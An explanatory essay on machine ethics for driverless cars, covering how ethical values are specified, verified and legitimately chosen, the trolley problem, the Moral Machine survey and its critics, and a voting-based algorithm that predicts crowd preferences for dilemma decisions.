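# Ethical choices by autonomous machines: specifying the values, verifying the behaviour, and the right to decide

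## Ethical choices by machines and the three problems they raise

Autonomous machines choose and act with little or no human supervision. Some, most notably driverless cars, share roads or homes with people, and their choices can determine who gets hurt. Machine ethics is the study of how to make such machines behave ethically, not how people ought to use them. It draws on moral philosophy, computer science and law, and most of its best-known examples involve driverless cars.

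For example, a driverless car with one passenger might come round a parked van and detect a pedestrian in its lane. It will probably hit her if it brakes in a straight line. Swerving would probably avoid her, but the car might hit a wall and injure the passenger. The sensors and brakes are working, and the passenger has no time to take over. The car's response depends on instructions that somebody wrote or training that somebody set up.

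The specification problem is to state how a self-driving car should weigh a pedestrian's safety against its passenger's, precisely enough for software to act on it. The verification problem is to show that the car behaves as stated on the road, in rain and at night, as well as in the simulator. The legitimacy problem is that whoever chose the weighting needs some right to choose it for a pedestrian who never bought the car or heard of the rule.

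Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. Suppose a manufacturer decides privately that its cars will accept any risk to pedestrians to spare the passenger. An engineer could write that rule in a few lines and prove that the software follows it, but a pedestrian could still ask what gave the company authority over her life. Suppose instead that a parliament, after long public debate, orders cars to give passengers and pedestrians equal weight. That rule is legitimate and clear, but a car will still break it if its camera system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. A legitimate body can also fail at specification if it tells carmakers to protect human life without saying what that means when two lives are at risk. The problems are not fully independent, because a test needs a requirement to test against, so a vague specification weakens all later verification.

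The literature often distinguishes two problems. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate the normative problem of what constraints an AI system should have from the technical problem of how to implement them. Legitimacy should be treated as a third problem, because a person can be correct about the constraints and still have no right to impose them.

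### The trolley problem and the choice made in advance

The swerving car resembles the trolley problem, a thought experiment that goes back to Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between two tracks, one with five workmen on it and the other with one. The tram will kill anyone on the chosen track. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing and executing an innocent man. Both cases exchange one life for five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one workman and are appalled by the idea of the judge executing an innocent man.

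The doctrine of double effect explains this by intention. The judge needs the man's death for his plan, while the driver merely foresees a death and would be glad if the man jumped clear. Foot came to prefer a different explanation, that negative duties to refrain from injuring others are generally stricter than positive duties to aid them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can, but the judge would be injuring one man in order to aid others.

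Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the puzzle its name in 1976. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, then moved the decision from the driver to a bystander beside a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and only lets five people die, so Foot's account seems to forbid throwing the switch. Thomson thought the bystander may throw it, but that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs, even though the numbers are the same. She tested whether the difference is that the surgeon needs the visitor to save the five, whereas the bystander could save the five even if the side track were empty. In her test, the side track loops back towards the five, so the bystander needs the body of the one man to stop the trolley. Turning the trolley still seemed permissible to her. People agree about many of these verdicts but much less about the principle behind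 them, which is a problem for anyone writing software that has to apply the principle.

On Foot's analysis, a driverless car is in roughly the same position as the tram driver. It is already moving towards someone, and it should do the least injury it can. People dispute how much such tidy cases matter for real cars, but the car and the human driver clearly differ in how much time there is to decide. A human driver has perhaps a second, and people forgive a bad reflex. Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that the car's response comes from logic that someone developed months or years earlier. The manufacturer has time to deliberate and take advice, so it cannot plead panic. Its choice is also a policy that applies to every car of the model and affects people whom nobody can yet identify.

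Handing the decision back to a human seldom helps. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, cites American highway design guidance that allows a driver at 100 km/h about 7 to 14 seconds (200 to 400 metres) to perceive and react to an unusual situation.

Goodall adapts an example of a crash decision from a 2012 New Yorker piece by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus: an automated car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can leave the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash. It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate one. Or it can try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course and causes a severe one if, as is likelier, it does not. To compare such options Goodall offers what he calls a primitive function:

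f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of one path, s(x) is the severity of outcome x, and P(x | X) is the probability of x if the car takes that path. The car computes this sum for each path and takes the one with the lowest total. Estimating the probabilities is the hard part technically, but the moral difficulty lies mostly in deciding how severe each outcome is.

Some invented numbers for the swerving car show why. Suppose braking has a 60% chance of injuring the pedestrian, swerving has a 50% chance of injuring the passenger, and both injuries have severity 10. Braking scores 6 and swerving scores 5, so the car swerves. The company then doubles the weight on passengers to please its customers. Swerving now scores 10, so the car brakes and probably injures the pedestrian, even though the road and the sensors are the same as before.

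Giving equal weight to everyone's harm does not remove the difficulty. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists and only one wears a helmet, minimising total harm means hitting the rider with the helmet, because he would suffer less. Many people would call that unfair to someone who took precautions. Following the law does not solve the problem either. If a branch blocks the lane, a sensible driver crosses the double yellow line when the way is clear, while a machine that follows the law literally waits until someone removes the branch. Ordinary driving raises the same issue in a milder form when a car crosses the centre line to give a cyclist room, which moves some risk from the cyclist to the oncoming traffic.

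### Kinds of ethical machine

Machines vary widely in how much of the ethics they handle themselves. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor starts with ethical impact agents, which are any machines whose actions help or harm people, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety. Moor's examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right sum and an aircraft device that warns the pilot when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information itself and works out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does the same but also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something), as normal adult humans do.

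Moor thought that research should aim at explicit agents and leave full ones to speculation. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree, and cars support this view. Automatic emergency braking is implicit. A planner that gives separate weights to harm to pedestrians and harm to passengers, and compares them in each new situation, has moved some way towards explicit, although it only does arithmetic. A pedestrian's complaint about such a car does not depend on whether the car is conscious. Czyszczoń (2025) has reopened the question of how useful the four classes are to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

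Designers also have to decide how the machine gets its values. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) borrow a distinction from the machine ethicists Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit. In a top-down design, engineers choose rules or a moral theory and build the decision procedure around them. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or rewards to tell right from wrong. A hybrid design starts with some rules or values and modifies them.

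Top-down designs are easier to inspect, but their general principles are abstract and conflict with one another, and a programmer has to fix one interpretation of each term. Charisi and colleagues doubt that bottom-up designs avoid choosing a moral theory, since somebody must still decide which features of a situation the system takes into account. If the training data record consequences but not motives, much of the theory has already been chosen. Goodall proposed a hybrid in three stages. The first uses widely agreed rules, such as preferring injury to death and property damage to injury, with braking and evading as the fallback where the rules give no answer. In the second, a neural network learns from human ratings of crashes, within the limits those rules set. The third requires the system to explain its decisions in ordinary language.

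Training a machine on many people's judgements is different from letting the public decide its values. Steingrüber and Baum argue that such training is a way of implementing values, and that either experts or the public could choose the judgements used. *Justice After Identity*, a 2026 paper on language models, similarly argues that a system trained to win the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, and that whether it is just is a separate question.

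### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks that those requirements are what people wanted. The car that steers into the helmeted motorcyclist may pass verification because it follows its specification, but fail validation because anyone who sees the result can tell that it isn't what people wanted.

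Methods of verification vary in strength. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system satisfies a precise property. Its most popular form, model checking, searches every state the model can reach. Testing is less exhaustive but can include real sensors and streets. Charisi and colleagues think a full proof of a complex machine is unrealistic, partly because its learned components are hard to verify formally, but they expect proofs about core parts to supply some of the evidence.

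Counting the miles a car has driven safely is a poor way to verify its ethical choices. Goodall reports that, based on American crash figures for 2009, a car would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 99% confidence that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Crashes that force a choice between two people are only a fraction of all crashes, so a good safety record is little evidence of how a car handles them. Goodall also worries that a manufacturer could hide a preference for the car's own passengers in a neural network, where it could be detected only from long-term crash trends.

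Validation can overlook people affected by a machine's choices. Charisi and colleagues describe it at one point as checking that the requirements are what the end-users want. The end-user of a car is its owner or passenger, so a carmaker could validate its product with thousands of happy customers without consulting any pedestrians.

### The right to decide

Moor observed that competence does not settle who should decide. A robot may be able to choose a woman's next meal, and she may still justifiably prefer to choose it herself. Thomson held that a bystander, a private person with no office, may take charge and turn the trolley, though she thought it right to feel a difference between the bystander and the driver, whom the company charges with everyone's safety. The bystander acts once, in an emergency, with nobody to ask, so the case does little to justify a manufacturer that sets a rule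 for a whole fleet without consulting the many people it could ask.

Legitimacy, the right to settle a choice for others, is also distinct from public acceptance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense of the term from a normative one. The sociologist Max Weber used the descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate when its members believe in it. The normative sense concerns whether the regime's power is justified. Surveys of what people want bear directly on descriptive legitimacy but only indirectly on normative legitimacy. A legitimate decision can also be a bad one. The political philosopher John Rawls held that an institution could be legitimate and still unjust.

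Philosophers have offered several grounds for normative legitimacy, and the oldest that matters here is consent. John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without agreeing to it, expressly or tacitly. This account fits the passenger, who could read the car's rule before getting in. But the pedestrian has agreed only if walking near a road counts as agreeing to whatever the cars on it are programmed to do, which is hard to believe.

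Jean-Jacques Rousseau instead sought the justification of laws in democracy. Steingrüber and Baum explain why this approach is appealing for AI. A proof that certain values were correct would justify imposing them, but reasonable people disagree about the values, and even about whether a single right answer exists. Without a proof, the justification has to be political, with everyone affected getting a say. Some defenders of democracy add that majorities tend to be right, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the electorate grows. Steingrüber and Baum reply that real voters almost never meet those conditions, and that the theorem assumes a correct answer exists, which the argument from disagreement had put in doubt. *Position* (2026), a paper on whose values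 AI should follow, adds that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms, so a fair procedure can still produce a bad rule.

Expertise is a competing basis for the right to decide. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than judging for themselves would. This argument is persuasive for braking distances but weaker for how to weigh lives, because people may disagree about who the experts are and the experts' own biases may enter the rule.

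The remaining basis for the right to decide is justification by reasons that everyone can accept. Rawls asked whether citizens could reasonably endorse the terms on which power coerces them. A rule that counts pedestrians and passengers equally might pass this test, but one that discounts pedestrians to sell cars very probably would not. The weakness is that this acceptance may be only hypothetical. Levitov (2010), in *Legitimacy beyond Consent*, objects to versions in which philosophers reason about what people would agree to and treat the actual beliefs of those being coerced as secondary. Steingrüber and Baum suspect that neither experts nor votes will be enough alone. That seems right for cars, since much of the question is about physics and much is not.

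### Nine cases

The nine cases below come from public opinion, academic proposals, law, engineering and road collisions, because no single field has had to face all three problems. The Moral Machine survey and an algorithm that decides dilemmas by simulated vote best show how far public preference can support legitimacy, and a proposal to let owners set their car's ethics best shows how far consent can. Germany's ethics commission and driving law are the clearest example of a state claiming the right to decide. Britain's standard of the careful and competent driver mainly concerns specification, as does a motion planner from Munich that expresses the distribution of risk mathematically. Two cases mainly concern verification. In one, researchers formally verified the ethical choices of a family of robots, and in the other, language models judge driving dilemmas, and their values are much harder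 to inspect. The collisions in Tempe and San Francisco required verification after the event, because investigators had to establish what a car had done and why.

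## The Moral Machine survey of public preferences

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare when it cannot spare everyone. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and three other universities launched it in June 2016 to learn what the public expects of such cars. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries, dependencies and territories had made by December 2017.

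### How the survey worked

In every dilemma, the brakes of a driverless car have suddenly failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way it kills one group of characters and spares another. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car. Visitors see a picture of each outcome and click on the one they prefer.

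A session consists of 13 dilemmas. The software generates one at random and uses the other twelve to test six attributes of the characters, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. Each dilemma also varies three attributes of the situation, for nine in all: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. With about 26 million possible combinations, hardly anyone sees the same dilemma twice.

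The researchers picked the nine attributes, which limited what the public could express a view on. Visitors could choose between the two pictures by any rule they liked, even one as simple as never swerving, but they could not answer that the car should have been driving more slowly.

Respondents recruited themselves. At the end of a session, the site showed visitors which characters they had spared most and how their priorities compared with everyone else's, and invited them to share the summary on social networks. About 2.3 million people took part, in ten languages, and the researchers inferred each visitor's country from their IP address. An optional questionnaire covered age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and the researchers used 492,921 completed questionnaires to compare groups of respondents.

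### The average marginal component effect

Because so much varies at once, a single answer reveals little about its motive. Someone who saves the three passengers in the example above may care about the boy's age, about the crossing signal or about passengers as such. To separate these motives the researchers calculated the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each attribute, which is the average change in the chance that respondents spare a group when that attribute changes and the rest vary at random. For age, the calculation in the supplement by Awad and colleagues amounts to this:

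AMCE = Σ [P(spared | young, r) − P(spared | old, r)] · P(r)

Here r is one combination of the other attributes, P(r) is the share of cases with that combination, and the sum runs over all combinations.

Suppose respondents judge 200 dilemmas between a child and an old man. In 100 of them, the child is in the car's lane and dies unless the car swerves, and respondents save the child 70 times. In the other 100, the old man is in the lane, and respondents save the child 80 times. Among characters in the lane, the child survives 70% of the time and the old man 20%, a difference of 0.50. Among characters outside the lane, the child survives 80% of the time and the old man 30%, also a difference of 0.50. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) for youth is the average of the two differences, 0.50.

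The same 200 answers also give an AMCE for inaction. Respondents let the car stay on course 30 times when the child was in the lane and 80 times when the old man was, for a total of 110 (55%). They made it swerve the other 90 times (45%). The AMCE for inaction is the difference between these shares, 0.10.

In the real data, dilemmas without crossing signals came up more often than dilemmas with them, so the team gave extra weight to answers to the rarer kinds of dilemma. The method assumes that people answer a dilemma the same way wherever it comes in the session and whichever outcome is on the left. The team tested both assumptions by recalculating the effects for each position separately, and the differences were small.

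An AMCE is easy to misread because it does not show how far respondents agree with one another. In the age dilemmas a younger group always faced an older one, so the published value of 0.49 means that respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. That value could come from a population in which 49% of people always save the young and 51% ignore age, or from one in which everyone favours the young to the same moderate degree. A legislator would want to know which, because only the first population is split over whether a car should consider age at all.

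The size of an AMCE also depends on which groups the software sets against each other. Awad and colleagues expected that adding an equal number of dilemmas between groups of the same kind, such as women against women, would halve the measured effects of species, age, gender, fitness and status without any change in people's opinions.

### What respondents preferred

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The next four were for sparing people crossing legally over jaywalkers, people of higher social status over those of lower status, the fit over the large, and women over men. The researchers calculated the status figure only from dilemmas between executives and homeless people. The two weakest preferences were for sparing pedestrians over passengers and, last, for inaction, which had an AMCE of 0.06, corresponding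 to a split of about 53 to 47 between staying on course and swerving.

The team also compared single characters with an ordinary adult. Respondents were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. They spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and they spared a criminal less often than a dog.

Respondents' own characteristics made little difference. None of the six characteristics in the questionnaire split people into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both preferred to spare women, for example, though women did so more strongly. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, treating each group's nine AMCEs as a point in nine-dimensional space and measuring the distance between contrasting groups. The distances were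 largest between older and younger respondents and between men and women. Conservatives and progressives gave similar answers.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each. Their software repeatedly merged the most similar countries and groups, which produced three large clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French ties. The labels are loose, since Vietnam and Qatar fall into the same subgroup as the United States and Canada. When the researchers divided the countries into nine clusters and paired each cluster with one of the nine regions of a standard cultural map, about 54% of countries fell in the cluster paired with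 their region, far more than in random groupings.

Respondents in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than those elsewhere, and Southern respondents had a stronger one. Southern respondents also cared less about sparing humans over pets and more about sparing women and fit people. All three clusters had a weak preference for sparing pedestrians and a moderate one for sparing people crossing legally.

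The survey's website publishes national scores on a scale where 0 is the weakest preference in any of 117 ranked countries and 1 is the strongest. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces the scores for four countries:

| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
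| Higher over lower status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Such a scale exaggerates disagreement. The national AMCEs for sparing more lives lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.6, so even Japanese respondents, whose zero could be mistaken for indifference to the number of lives, saved the larger group about 70% of the time. Countries differ mostly in how strongly they hold a preference.

Some of the differences between countries correlate with culture and institutions. In countries that sociologists class as individualistic, respondents had stronger preferences for saving more lives (a rank correlation of 0.50) and for saving the young (0.43). Awad and colleagues connect the second result with collectivist cultures' respect for older people. Where the rule of law is stronger, respondents were less inclined to spare jaywalkers (0.30), but the effect is small. An increase of one standard deviation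 on the World Bank's rule-of-law index is associated with a difference of 3.4 percentage points. The preference for saving women was stronger in countries where women's health and survival are better (0.29).

Respondents in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more (0.41). Awad and colleagues suggest that people who live with inequality may absorb it into their moral preferences. They also note that richer people are probably overrepresented among the respondents, especially in unequal countries, so the figure may partly reflect well-off respondents choosing to save people like themselves. A manufacturer that followed this preference would build cars that protect their wealthy owners by endangering other people.

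### Who answered

The survey's sample was large, but it was self-selected and not representative. About 70% of respondents were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The researchers reweighted the American answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, and the effects kept their direction and order, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers. They acknowledge that reweighting has limits, since women who visited the site may differ from women who did not.

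They also argue that their respondents resemble the tech-savvy people who are likely to buy driverless cars first. That helps a company predict its sales, but it doesn't help pedestrians who will never own one of these cars. Unfortunately, the one preference that changes under reweighting concerns pedestrians and passengers, a question on which carmakers have to take a position.

Two critics of the survey provide better evidence that its main findings are not an accident of who visited the site. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) put simplified versions of the dilemmas to people from Britain and the United States, selected to approximate the national populations. When these people had to choose one group or the other, their answers closely matched the worldwide results. Neither paper includes a comparable check for most of the other 128 countries.

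### Certain deaths and recognisable victims

In the survey's dilemmas, the car can identify each character as a doctor, a child or a criminal, and predict exactly who will die. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic but defend it as necessary to keep the project manageable. They add that society needs an agreed rule for such dilemmas, however rare they are.

The defence is reasonable for a study of moral psychology, but anyone programming a car needs more than the survey provides. A real planner has to compare uncertain outcomes, and Goodall's formula needs a severity for each one, which an AMCE does not supply. The AMCE for age records how often people chose to save the young over the old when each option meant certain death for one of them. It does not measure how much extra risk to an old man people would accept to reduce the risk to a child. It also does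 not cover injuries, because every victim in the survey dies.

The attributes also differ in how well a car could use them. A car with a camera can count people and, with some errors, tell a child from an adult, but it cannot detect that someone is an executive. Bigman and Gray point out that a car that ignores gender, age and class, or fails to detect them, treats people equally in practice, and that this is closer to what current cars can do. The preferences about numbers, crossing signals and passengers are therefore more useful for specification than those about status or fitness, whether or not the latter are defensible.

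### Equal treatment

A visitor who thought a car should ignore gender had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray argued that people seemed to want cars to spare women over men, or the rich over the poor, because this option was missing, not because they really wanted to discriminate.

In their first study, they randomly assigned 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons (after exclusions) to two groups. One group had to choose between, for example, a car that kills men to save women and a car that does the reverse. The other group could also choose a car that treats the lives of men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% also wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common choice for seven of the eight attributes, the exception being the number of lives.

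The option to treat people equally did not mention killing, so some participants might have picked it because it sounded pleasant. The second study, with 843 Americans, therefore replaced it with a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment remained high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, and the other also considered personal features such as age and gender. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first. Bigman and Gray argue that if the website had forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the results might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that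 the public wants racist cars.

In a reply published alongside the critique, Awad and colleagues noted that a respondent who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored age in every dilemma, and that if millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero. They also thought the wording of the first study still mattered, because the third option could be described just as accurately as a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people, which sounds much less attractive. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in the second study than in the first. Some of that drop may reflect the different sample, because the second study used an online panel that was not selected to match the population.

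The reply also reported new data from 585,531 visitors who, after their 13 dilemmas, had adjusted sliders to show how much each attribute should matter. The midpoint of a slider meant equal treatment. The most common answer was the midpoint for gender, fitness, inaction and the choice between pedestrians and passengers, but it favoured one side for species, number of lives, age and legality. Visitors contradicted themselves only on social status, favouring executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but asking for equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues took this as a sign of an implicit bias that people would not want a car to act on.

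The sliders are weaker evidence than they look, because each one started at a position estimated from the visitor's own forced choices. Almost everyone moved at least one slider, but a starting point can still influence where people stop. But the two teams agree on more than the exchange suggests. By both methods, people want cars to save more lives and, when they can say so, to ignore gender, fitness and status. The two teams disagree about age, the personal feature with the largest effect among humans, and neither method settles the question. Later researchers have taken the criticism seriously. For instance, *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, a 2025 study of group discussions about a driverless car, let participants choose a rule that treats all lives equally.

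### From preferences to norms

Even a perfect survey would only establish what people prefer. In *The Immoral Machine*, Harris (2019) divides the case for using the Moral Machine results into four steps and rejects each one. First, researchers discover which outcomes the public prefers. Second, they claim that the public accepts those outcomes, and persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions. Third, they presume that citizens' agreement makes it morally permissible to act on the preferences. Fourth, they conclude that manufacturers may program cars to sacrifice people outside the vehicle to save those inside.

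The third step matters most. A homeless man in the road can accept that most respondents would rather save an executive and still deny that this gives anyone permission to kill him. They lose nothing by agreeing, and he was not party to their agreement. The fourth step is doubtful even if we accept the survey's results, because respondents slightly preferred saving pedestrians to saving passengers.

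Awad and colleagues did not endorse this argument in full. They wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy, that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word, and that they were not suggesting cars should discriminate on any of the grounds in the survey. They said they wanted to start a global conversation and inform the companies and governments that will make the rules. They argued that citizens who reject a rule may refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, and that the safety benefits would then be lost. But they also called the three strongest preferences possible building blocks for machine ethics, and ended by looking forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Harris's reading is uncharitable, but passages like that one help explain it.

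Other critics drew more practical conclusions. Nagler and Helbing (2018) proposed that cars should randomise such decisions and give everyone the same weight, because they feared that any favoured group would lose its incentive to reduce risks for everyone else. This is a good argument against weighting by status, but a car that chose at random between killing one person and killing five would violate the preference that both surveys support most clearly. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) titled their letter to *Nature* *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. That seems right if it means that the data should not be a source of rules, but too strong if policymaking includes preparing for public reactions. Germany's ethics commission had already rejected distinctions based on personal features such as age, and Awad and colleagues warned that a government with such a policy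 will have to explain it when a car kills a child to spare an adult.

The survey can therefore contribute to legitimacy mainly in the descriptive sense, by helping to predict whether people will consider a rule acceptable, but it does not give the rule authority. Visitors to the site chose what the car should do. They were not asked who should decide, or whether they would accept the majority's answer if they were the ones in the road. The survey was also not much like an election, since visitors could play as many sessions as they wished and most of the world's population never took part.

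The survey's 40 million choices cannot be used to verify a car's behaviour, because whether a car would spare the larger group depends on its sensors, software and brakes, which the survey did not test. Researchers have since compared language models with the human AMCEs, as in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), but a close match shows only that a model answers like the average visitor. The averages also do not determine what a car should do in a particular dilemma, where a preference for the young may conflict with a preference for people crossing legally. Some of the survey's researchers, working with others, tried to resolve such conflicts by training a voting algorithm on the individual choices.

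## An algorithm that decides dilemmas by simulated vote

Philosophers do not agree on the principles a car should follow in a dilemma. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a system that decides without such principles. It predicts how 1.3 million people would vote on the dilemma and chooses the option that the predictions favour. The system is a last resort, for cases in which the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle what to do. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) calls the general approach virtual democracy. Software learns a model of each person's preferences and combines the models' predictions whenever a decision is needed. According to *Generative Social Choice* (2023), applications of virtual democracy also include food donations and kidney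 exchange.

### From pairwise choices to a decision

The first of the system's four steps is data collection, in which voters compare pairs of outcomes. The team used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine, about 14 each. It described every outcome by 23 features: how many of each of the 20 character types die, how many characters die in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

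The second step learns a model of each voter. It is a random-utility model, which assumes that a person's liking for an option varies a little each time they consider it. For a voter with weights β, the utility of option x is

U(x) = β · x + noise

Here β · x means multiplying each feature of the option by the voter's weight for that feature and adding up the results. The noise follows a normal distribution with a variance of ½. The voter picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment, so the chance of preferring x to z is

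P(x over z) = Φ(β · x − β · z)

The cumulative normal distribution function Φ gives 50% when the two options score the same, 84% when x is ahead by 1 and 98% when x is ahead by 2. The software looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

A car cannot run a million models in a split second, so the third step merges them into one summary model by averaging their weights. In the fourth step, the car scores each available option with the averaged weights and chooses the one that scores highest.

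The case for calling this short sum a vote rests on a theorem. The summary model describes an imaginary electorate, in which the share of voters with a given ranking is the probability that the model produces that ranking. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b has at least as many voters as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, in such a model, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates all the others. They also proved that an option that swap-dominates all the others wins or ties for first place under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never makes an option do worse because it rose in someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions.

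### Three voters and three options

Suppose a car has three options. Option A kills four pedestrians, option B kills one pedestrian and one passenger, and option C kills two passengers. Ann, Bob and Cara have the following invented weights:

| Voter | Weight per pedestrian | Weight per passenger | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 | −8 | A, B, C |
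| Bob | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 | −8 | A, B, C |
| Cara | −4 | −7 | −16 | −11 | −14 | B, C, A |
| Average | −2 | −5 | −8 | −7 | −10 | B, A, C |

Plurality, which counts first places, picks A by two votes to one. The veto rule picks the option with the fewest last places, which is B, because B never comes last, while A does once and C twice. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so A and B tie at four points each. With the same three ballots, four people therefore die under one rule and two under another.

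Neither A nor B swap-dominates the other in these ballots. Two people rank the options A, B, C and nobody ranks them B, A, C, so B does not dominate A. But one person ranks them B, C, A and nobody ranks them A, C, B, so A does not dominate B either.

The paper also assumes that a single random-utility model can represent the whole electorate. With the average weights, the imaginary electorate puts B first about 84% of the time and almost never puts it last. B now wins under plurality, veto and Borda.

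This agreement comes from averaging the three models, not from the voters themselves. If the software kept the models separate and pooled their predicted ballots, noise included, A would still get about 56% of the first places and win under plurality. Averaging turns a disagreement about values into one set of values with some noise around it. It also gives Cara more influence than Ann or Bob, because her weights are larger. In this model, larger weights mean that a person's choices depend less on noise, so people who answer consistently affect the average more than people who hesitate.

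### What the accuracy figures measure

The researchers first tested the system on synthetic voters whose true weights they knew. The learned models produced the right winner in 84.3% of tests with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4% with 100. Visitors to the Moral Machine supplied about 14 comparisons each, fewer than the 23 weights the software had to estimate.

The figures for the real data are higher, at 98.2% for dilemmas with two options, falling to 95.1% with ten. But the correct answer in these tests was the Borda winner among ballots drawn from the learned voter models, so the figures show only that averaging the models loses little of what they contain. They could be just as high if the models misrepresented the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what the 1.3 million people would have chosen.

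The team expects much of the noise from careless answers to cancel out across so many voters. Averaging cancels only random errors, so if the Moral Machine's forced choices pushed most visitors towards saving executives, the average would still have that bias. The team also points to later work that assumes everyone's weights come from a common distribution and uses all the answers to estimate each voter's weights. This improves the predictions, but it also moves each person's simulated vote towards what other people think.

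### A vote on food donations

The closest thing to a field use is an algorithm that recommends who should receive donated food. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019, *WeBuildAI*) spent a year designing it with the people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. A dispatcher picks a recipient for each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so short drives can conflict with helping the neediest, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

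The project built 23 voter models: three for employees, eight for people from recipient organisations, six for volunteers (one of these for a couple) and six for donors. All but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how food rescue works. Staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests.

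Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in up to eight factors, including travel time, poverty rate and the time since their last donation. Software then fitted the same kind of random-utility model as in the car system. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, compared it with the learned model without knowing which was which, and picked the one that represented them better. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rule. Lee and colleagues report that the learned models for 14 participants averaged 83% accuracy on 50 new comparisons, with a range of 56% to 94%.

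For each donation, every model ranks the eligible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Kahng and colleagues proved that the Borda count is robust to errors in the voter models, meaning it tends to give the same result on predicted preferences as on true ones. Voting rules that always follow the majority in each pairwise contest lack this property.

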